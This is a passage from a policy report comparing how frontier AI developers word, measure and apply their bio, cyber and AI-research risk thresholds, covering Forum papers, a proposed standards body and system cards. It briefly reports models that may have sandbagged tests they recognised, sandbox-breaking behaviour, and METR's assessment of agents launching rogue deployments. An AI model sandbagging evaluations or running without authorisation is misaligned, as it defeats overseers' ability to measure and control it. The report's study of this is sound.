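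An appendix gives each member's wording, and some of the variations are more than slight. Google DeepMind's threshold at the time concerned a "low-resourced actor", who could be an expert. The shared version also uses "or" where Amazon and Microsoft used "and": Amazon required that a non-expert be able to "produce and deploy" a weapon, and Microsoft's text had "develop and deliver". A model that helped a novice make a weapon but not release it would fit the shared description without crossing either company's threshold.

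In the same brief, the Forum is quite open about what its members had not settled:

| Part of the threshold | What the members agreed | What each company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Uplift to low-skilled people matters | Whether to have thresholds for experts and state programmes |
| How much help | It must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material" | What those words mean |
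| Baseline | Some comparison is necessary | A fixed year, or whatever is available now |
| Evidence | Several kinds of test, judged together | Which combination is enough |
| Consequence | Further assessment or stronger safeguards | Which safeguards, and whether to release |

Alder and Birch, the invented developers from the first section, could both endorse this consensus and still disagree about equally capable models. Alder's baseline (the tools of 2021) and Birch's (the models already on the market) both count as "other available resources", and the Forum's text gives no reason to prefer either.

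The brief lists five abilities that would suggest a model is near the threshold: expert-level reasoning about how to create a threat, help with acquiring materials, help with design, help with release, and biological research carried out by the model alone. If companies test for the same five abilities, outsiders will at least be able to compare the results. However, the Forum again says that a model should do these things "significantly better" than the baseline allows, and it does not define "significantly" for the individual tests either.

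Some members have since changed the wording they had in May 2025. Google DeepMind's current threshold depends on additional expected harm at severe scale, which its May 2025 wording did not mention. Anthropic's May 2025 text was the closest to the shared version, with the same "or" and a baseline of the online resources of 2023. Anthropic has since dropped both from its threshold for known weapons and added the condition about catastrophic damage. A model could now meet the 2025 consensus definition without crossing either company's threshold.

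### Two decisions and six ways of counting rivals

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* distinguished two kinds of threshold. A model reaches an "enabling capability threshold" when it could contribute to extreme harm if released without extra safeguards, and it then receives closer scrutiny. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" is the test that such a model must pass, with its safeguards in place, before the developer releases it or trains it further.

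The Forum's members agree least on the release decision. Their capability thresholds have a good deal in common, at least in biology, but for release the Forum can only list what each company says. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon's must "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft's must "effectively reduce" it. Meta's risk rating depends partly on how it plans to release the model, so the same model could be rated moderate risk if Meta hosts it on its own servers and high risk if Meta releases the weights.

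The members also agreed on the broad dangers a framework should cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The Forum reports that every member's framework covered at least two of the three, which guarantees only that any two members had one danger in common. The autonomy category includes both a model that acts against its developer's wishes and one that speeds up AI research, which the frameworks treat as separate dangers with different thresholds.

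The Forum describes the relevant severity of economic damage as "tens of billions of dollars", while OpenAI's framework uses hundreds of billions. The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard definition. Its figure is probably best read as an indication of scale, because a strict reading would make the gap between the Forum and OpenAI, one of its founders, the largest in this report.

The hardest open question in the June report is how to treat what rivals have already released. A developer can measure risk against a fixed date, which is consistent but could hold the company back while less careful competitors go ahead. Or it can count only the risk its model adds, which invites the gradual rise in total risk discussed earlier. (The Forum calls this "risk creep".) Its members had six different arrangements:

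| Member | How rivals' models counted in June 2025 | Condition on using this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similar system without comparable protection | Confirm that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | Could reconsider its safeguards if a rival passed one of its thresholds without equivalent measures | Stay more conservative than the rival and argue for regulation |
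| Google DeepMind | Its adoption of safeguards "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones | For weaker security, similar models must be widely available and not have demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
| Microsoft | Measured uplift beyond current tools, including open-weight models | None recorded |
| Meta | Counted only "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including rival models, could not enable | None recorded |
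| Amazon | Measured uplift beyond other public research and tools | None recorded |

Anthropic replaced its arrangement in February 2026. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than press coverage of its 2025 revision suggested, because the company must confirm that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its promise to remain more protective than the rival limits the company less, because even very weak safeguards would satisfy that promise if the rival had none.

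The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as stringent as "the current ecosystem baseline", and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This could slow a race to the bottom, but the Forum doesn't define the baseline. If three developers' classifiers stop 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests, the baseline could be 80% (the weakest developer), 95% (the middle one) or about 91% (the average). If it is 80%, all three developers already comply, and the two stronger ones could weaken their classifiers to 80% and still comply.

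### The Forum's work in 2026

In August 2026 the Forum's workstream on frameworks still listed the June 2025 report as its newest paper. The Forum published a paper on frameworks and cyber risk in February 2026, but its members have not announced a shared meaning of "significant" or a shared baseline in biology. Most of the Forum's other work in 2026 has been about security and incidents. It gave evidence to a congressional hearing on AI security in June. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) published a brief arguing that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are different tools, and that treating them as one would produce rules too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight.

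A draft from November comes closer to a common measure. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a proposed scale, for all developers to use, that rates how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards against cyber misuse. The rating depends most on what an attacker gains beyond existing tools, so its baseline moves as those tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026. If the members adopt the scale, they will have agreed on how to grade failures of safeguards, but that would not settle when a model needs them.

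### The proposed Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI led by the United States. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that he wanted to follow the model of FINRA and avoid creating a new federal agency. (Hassabis has since given up running Google's AI work and become Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).)

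FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, is a form of self-regulation with strong legal backing. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A broker who breaks the rules can lose the right to work in the industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* in late July, three policy experts thought the industry and the administration might soon agree on a similar body for AI, and that its effectiveness would depend on the details of its design.

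The companies have confirmed little. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with other developers on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's reported name, timetable and functions all come from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news outlet The Information for an article published on 24 September.

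| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hassabis proposed a US-led body on the FINRA model | His public proposal in July |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body | OpenAI's statement of 15 September |
| The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Unnamed sources |
| It would operate without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| It would start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
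| It would have the four functions described below | Unnamed sources |
| It launched formally in October | A news aggregator, with no first-hand confirmation |

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* is the original source for most of this. 李 gives a fuller account of it in Chinese in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Other outlets repeated the story without adding independent support. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says The Next Web had not verified it. None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December, so the authority is best treated as a plan.

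According to 李, the authority would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out what the developers' existing voluntary commitments require in practice, and accredit auditors. Clarifying the commitments bears most directly on convergence, because two companies that both promise "robust" safeguards can currently mean different things by it. An authority might require, for example, that accredited testers spend 200 hours attacking each company's classifiers and publish how often they succeeded. This would make the two promises comparable even if the companies' frameworks did not change.

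The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already runs some tests, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group was also considering people to lead the authority, including the former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and METR's founder Beth Barnes as a possible scientific adviser, though it had not approached everyone on its list. If Barnes took the post, METR would lose some of its independence as a critic of the companies.

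The plan changed between July and September. The three companies first wanted a body with federal involvement, but Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to 李, the White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. This removed the federal involvement that gives the FINRA model its force. No one has said what the authority could do to a developer that failed or declined a test.

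### Objections to a common standard

Meta is the most important absentee. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. 李 relays the stronger claim that opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stalled the earlier public-private plan. These accounts are better evidence that Meta has resisted this form of industry-wide coordination than of its reasons. A company in Meta's position could reasonably object that three of its competitors would be writing rules to fit their own practices.

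Meta has accepted some joint commitments, however. It belongs to the Forum and signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying that signatories will have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed a declaration promising to develop and follow common technical standards. Meta had not signed it, and neither had Google, despite its support for the authority, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers involved in all four efforts, so wider agreement would have to begin with companies that have so far joined only some of them.

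A second worry is that the authority would shut out developers of open-weight models. 李 reports that the group did not expect to include Meta and many open-model developers in the first round of assessments, though it might do so once their models were capable enough. That would spare them the cost of testing at first, but the three founders would meanwhile write the rules and could include some that open-weight developers cannot meet. Any developer can test a model before release, but only one that controls access to its model can promise to cut off a dangerous user afterwards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned more generally against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat".

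The authority could best answer the charge of favouritism by basing its rules on what a model can do and how much risk remains, and letting developers meet them in different ways. Some open-model developers would still fail, because a model that can help novices make weapons would not meet a fair standard if its developer cannot limit that help.

US antitrust law limits what the developers can agree to, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts often accept joint technical and safety standards, especially when the process is open and the purpose is genuine, but they are much more suspicious when competitors agree to produce less or delay their products. A shared method for measuring uplift is therefore fairly safe legally, while a joint promise to hold back any model that crosses a threshold is riskier, even if the motive is good. Amodei's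 call in September for developers to coordinate on the pace of progress raises the same legal problem. Four developers have already been sued on antitrust grounds, which gives every company's lawyers a reason to be careful about what their colleagues agree to in meetings, even though a lawsuit alone doesn't prove wrongdoing.

The companies can reduce this risk by publishing the standards, letting other developers take part, and leaving each company to make its own decision about release. Government supervision would probably help too, which makes its loss more serious. But these precautions limit how far the companies can converge. They can agree on how to word a threshold and how to measure whether a model has crossed it, but they have good legal reason not to agree on what to do once it has.

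Some critics expect little from such a body. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about a risk by setting up a new institution without solving the problem. The Forum's record gives this some support, since it identified the missing definition of "significant" in May 2025 and its members have yet to announce one. An authority with accredited auditors could do more than a body that publishes briefs, provided that developers had to act on the auditors' findings.

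### What a joint paper can prove

A consensus paper is good evidence of what an industry body's members are willing to say together. Six companies with different frameworks will tend to settle on wording that each can accept without changing anything, which is why the shared biology threshold has "or" where some members had "and". Such agreement also isn't guaranteed to last, as Anthropic showed when it removed cyber threats from its main policy.

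The papers are more reliable on disagreement. Companies have an interest in appearing united, so there is little reason to doubt them when they jointly report that they have no common baseline or common meaning for "significant". The papers offer almost no evidence on whether a member would hold back a model that crossed the shared threshold. The companies' decisions about particular models are a much better guide to that.

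## How developers applied their thresholds to comparable models

When two companies release similarly capable models within weeks of each other, their system cards show how each applied its own threshold to much the same capability. The closest match so far came in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the research organisation Epoch AI found Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost level on its index of general capability.

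Most other pairs of models are less evenly matched. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's June model still fell short of Anthropic's Mythos models, so a milder verdict on it could have been correct. The developers also choose and run most of the tests themselves. With so few cases, a difference between two verdicts could come from the models, the tests or the companies' standards.

In the table, High and CB-1 are the lower biological thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Critical and CB-2 are the upper ones.

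| Date | Developer | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Biology: stronger protections as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology: High, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | No system card at release |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biology: early-warning level reached |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber: High, as a precaution |
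| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research: not crossed |
| February–March 2026 | Meta | Internal models | No separate verdict; part of METR's four-company pilot |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Biology: CB-2 not crossed |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber: High, below Critical |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Biology: CB-1 crossed, CB-2 not. AI research: low risk |
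| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber: Critical |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Cyber: Critical |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Biology: CB-2 not crossed. AI research: not crossed |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology: High. Cyber: Critical. AI research: High |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | Biology: High. Cyber: Critical. AI research: below High |

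### Biology in 2025: protection without proof

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, although the company had not established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the protections unless Anthropic could determine that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

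OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It treated the model as High in biology, though it stated in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning level for such weapons, which is below the critical level, and also added protections.

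None of the three companies showed that its model had crossed the threshold. Each acted "as a precaution" because it could not rule this out, and companies can differ in how much doubt they tolerate. Suppose two developers have the same threshold and both see a 15% chance that a new model has crossed it. If one adds safeguards at 10% and the other at 30%, only the first will act. The three decisions of 2025 therefore show that the companies responded to uncertainty in a similar way, but they are weak evidence of whether the thresholds were the same. The decisions were also not fully independent, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind could see what Anthropic had already done.

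As a precaution, Anthropic used classifiers to screen for help with extended weapons work and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which would give the company a chance to notice. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, and it let some users work without the classifiers.

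### Biology in 2026: between the lower and upper thresholds

By September 2026 Anthropic no longer relied on precaution at the lower threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model had crossed CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", that it had not crossed CB-2.

In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model can help a capable team without being able to replace a specialist the team lacks. However, Anthropic had reworded CB-2 the month before, and its description of Mythos 5 sounds close to CBRN-4, the upper threshold of 2025, which the model might well have crossed.

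Anthropic published more detail about Mythos 5.2. It had teams use the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that CB-2 remained uncrossed, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed its mind.

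OpenAI reached a similar position on GPT-6.2 Astra, rating it High but not Critical, though it relied on quite different evidence. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test, based on 21 results from seven academics, in which the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. In a second test, the outside testers Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. The second test is relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold because a model can reach it through automation, a route with no direct counterpart in CB-2.

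The testers also disagreed. OpenAI found very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, whereas Sequitur found large improvements and SecureBio, another outside group, found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. This is speculation, but OpenAI did report more signs that the model knew when it was being tested than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's 5.2 models more often voiced a suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold is less reassuring if the model may behave differently outside the test.

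The two companies' verdicts still agree most closely on biology. Both now treat their leading models as able to help novices with known weapons, and neither has declared its upper threshold crossed. OpenAI has started preparing for a model that will cross its upper threshold, and is developing four scenarios to decide which safeguards that model would need.

Even within one company, models on the same side of the thresholds can get different safeguards. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5, released in July, on the same side of its thresholds as Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought that Opus 5 looked slightly better at virology. Yet Anthropic gave Opus 5 lighter safeguards than it gave Fable 5, with classifiers that intervened 85% less often overall. Anthropic considered Opus 5 weaker in practice because it spent effort on unproductive checking and misjudged the scope of tasks. This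 may be right, but the thresholds do not make distinctions that fine.

### Cyber ratings and a common test

OpenAI took about seven months to go from its first High rating for cyber to its first Critical one. In February 2026, it took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) quotes OpenAI as rating both GPT-5.6 Sol and a specialist version of it High but below Critical. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

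Anthropic issued no matching ratings under its main policy, which by then had no cyber threshold. It still withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release when it announced the model on 7 April. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has the closest thing to a common measure. It built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

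The Institute then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published accounts of the result differ. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder reported 2 completions in 10 attempts, while Slashdot and the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported 3.

| Account | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, April | 3 of 10 | Not included |
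| Axios and The Decoder | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Slashdot | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AI Security Institute, May | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |

Slashdot probably swapped the two models' results, because the Institute had already published 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. The Institute says it had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which accounts for the rise from 3 to 6 in May, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 also gained a completion that month. A chart reproduced by The Decoder labels the OpenAI model GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialist version with fewer refusals. The Institute may therefore have tested a different version, though it calls the model GPT-5.5 in its own text.

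Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models with much confidence. Even the May gap, 6 completions against 3, could easily be luck. If the models were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 37% of the time. The models also performed similarly on the Institute's shorter expert-level challenges, where Slashdot reported success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

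Anthropic nonetheless restricted Mythos Preview, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 as a general product with safeguards. GPT-5.5 must have been below Critical, because OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. So in the spring of 2026, Anthropic placed the tighter restriction on a model of roughly similar measured ability, even though its main policy had no cyber threshold. This is the clearest case of framework texts poorly predicting what companies do.

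Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have had abilities that the simulation didn't capture. Its newer version did better on a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no other model had completed. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, and pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. The simulation can't settle this because its network has no active defenders and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems, so a model could complete the simulation every time without reaching that threshold.

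Since then the companies' decisions have become more alike. On 1 September, Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released, and OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating. Both companies offered the general public a version with safeguards and limited the most dangerous functions to approved users.

### AI research: different tests, different answers

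In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, while OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for what it calls AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at that level. Two equally capable models could easily receive these different verdicts, because High concerns researchers' productivity and Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress.

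On 6 September, ten weeks before it released its first model at High, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The order makes sense because the High threshold refers to a mid-career engineer, who does more than an intern. But the intern was a research goal, not a threshold, so reaching it did not by itself require new safeguards.

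The companies also look at different evidence. OpenAI ran five kinds of test on GPT-6.2 Astra, such as diagnosing past experiments that failed and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. Anthropic relies more on the pace of its research as a whole. For the 5.1 models in September, it reported that AI was speeding up its research in line with current trends and that the models remained well below its human researchers. Anthropic presented this as a judgment that the risk was low, not as a finding about the capability threshold.

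In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed that threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, so he objected strongly when Anthropic declared days later that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. METR's estimate did not concern Mythos 5.2 itself, so it does not refute Anthropic's verdict, but it does show that the margin for error was small. A year of progress takes about 6.3 months at 1.9 times the normal pace and 6 months at twice the pace, and nobody can yet measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to be sure of that ten-day difference.

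OpenAI had a similar borderline case. It placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI research and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, although its own version of Epoch's index showed only a very small gap between them. Other tests separated the two models more clearly, but a company that chose slightly different tests could have put both on the same side of the threshold.

The measures that followed had much in common. OpenAI worried that a model might corrupt the research behind later decisions or run without authorisation, and it expanded its monitoring and contained models more strictly during internal training and testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on monitoring the internal use of models, confining them during training and protecting their weights. Anthropic was therefore already using the same broad kinds of protection that OpenAI strengthened after declaring that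 its threshold had been crossed. Outsiders have much less evidence about which company's protections work better.

### Whether the safeguards and release terms were alike

By November the two companies were selling access to their leading models in much the same way.

| Type of user | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5.2, with classifiers for cyber and biology | GPT-6.2 Astra, with standard safeguards |
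| Approved cyber specialists | Mythos 5.2, through a verification programme | Fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra for an approved group; GPT-6 Cyber for selected partners and defenders |
| Approved biologists | Mythos 5.2, through a separate verification programme | GPT-Rosalind-6, with "trust-based access" |
| Customers of security products | Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.2 | Products from approved partners that use OpenAI's cyber models |

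Anthropic described its terms in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI set out equivalent terms for biology in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) and announced its latest specialist security model in *GPT-6 Cyber*. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and offered it first to selected partners, security teams and trusted defenders.

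OpenAI trains separate models for specialists, whereas Anthropic gives them its general model with looser safeguards. The companies also respond differently when ordinary users ask for something risky. If Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic has an older, less capable model answer it (Claude Opus 4.8 for cyber, Claude Opus 5 for biology).

OpenAI's programme for cyber specialists, Daybreak, has two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Daybreak Blue gives defenders a general model without some of its screening, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for riskier work. Applicants have to prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about their use, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. In August, OpenAI published how often each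 arrangement completed a set of sensitive requests:

| Arrangement | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

The large step is therefore between Blue and Red, so how well OpenAI vets Daybreak Red members matters much more than whom it admits to Blue.

Anthropic reported that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and says its safeguards are just as robust. These are relative changes, so the 60% fall could mean that the share of cyber requests blocked went from 10% to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%. OpenAI's figures cover sensitive requests, while Anthropic's cover requests in ordinary use, so we can't tell from them which company is stricter. To allow that comparison, both companies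 would have to test their models on the same requests and publish the results.

The similarity is also weaker evidence of shared standards than it appears, because the US government was involved in some releases. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.6 was initially available in June only to users the White House had approved. Companies under the same pressure can adopt the same terms even if they disagree about the danger. They may also have had commercial reasons, since offering a guarded version to the public and another to vetted specialists lets a company sell a dangerous model to almost everyone.

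### METR's pilot with four developers

METR has made the broadest attempt to assess several developers on the same basis. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company also gave METR the models' unedited written reasoning and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

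METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It asked whether agents could do harm, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change considerably within months.

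Of the four companies, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered misaligned models in their frameworks as of December 2025, so the other two had no threshold corresponding to the finding. A shared assessment can therefore reveal a risk that only some companies' rules would require them to act on. Anthropic later raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

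The pilot can't show which company was safest, because METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. METR also let companies withdraw silently before approving the use of their confidential information, and remove or anonymise that information. It says that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It takes no payment for this work, but companies give it free access to their models.

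These concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR had sometimes had to accept such a right in earlier work. METR stands by the report's conclusions. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026 and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

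## Attempts to calculate a common threshold

Most of the verdicts described so far rested on judgement of words such as "meaningful" or "significantly". Some researchers want to replace part of that judgement with a calculation. They would decide how much harm is acceptable, then work out what capabilities a model would need to exceed that limit. Two developers that accepted the same limit and the same calculation would have the same threshold, even if they worded it differently.

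### The case for starting from risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the general argument for risk thresholds. Such a threshold might, for example, prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. In US aviation, by comparison, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

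Setting thresholds in expected deaths makes different dangers comparable. Suppose a developer's biology threshold allows 40 expected deaths a year and its cyber threshold allows 2. This difference would be obvious if both limits were stated in expected deaths, but not if they were stated as descriptions of capabilities. Once the developer saw it, it could move effort from cyber to biology. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after a worrying result, that the risk is acceptable.

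That second benefit is only partial, because a company that cannot move the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate, and AI risk estimates are uncertain enough to easily allow this. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into steps and asking separate assessors to judge one step each, which would make the total harder to manipulate.

They recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, not the risk threshold, to decide releases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts the second step.

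### From attacks to expected harm

For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues divide the danger into pathways, meaning kinds of attack such as phishing or ransomware. The expected harm from one pathway in a year is:

Hⱼ = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

The letter j labels the pathway. N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Researchers calculate H twice for each pathway, with AI and without it, and add up the differences to find AI's contribution, D:

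D = Σⱼ (Hⱼ with AI − Hⱼ without AI)

The last step adjusts for how the developer releases the model:

Dᵣ = sᵣ × D

Here r is the type of release and s is a multiplier for exposure. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, higher for open weights because users can remove the safeguards, and lower for access limited to vetted customers.

An invented example has two pathways:

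| Pathway | Without AI | With AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails ($5,000 per success) | 1,000,000 attempts, 1% succeed: $50 million | 1,400,000 attempts, 1.5% succeed: $105 million | $55 million |
| Ransomware ($2 million per success) | 1,000 attempts, 10% succeed: $200 million | 1,200 attempts, 15% succeed: $360 million | $160 million |

With public access, the model adds $215 million of harm a year. Releasing open weights would add $430 million if their exposure multiplier is 2, and vetted access would add about $11 million if its multiplier is 0.05. A developer that accepted no more than $100 million a year would have to cut exposure to about 47% of the public level (100 ÷ 215).

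For an attack with several stages, P is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Four stages at 80% each give 41%. If attackers can complete a stage in more than one way, their chance of completing it is higher. Two independent routes at 10% each give 19%.

This structure would help with two of the disagreements described earlier. It requires everyone to choose the same baseline, and it makes the type of release part of the calculation. It led Anterola and colleagues to a different result for each danger:

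| Danger | Unit | Result |
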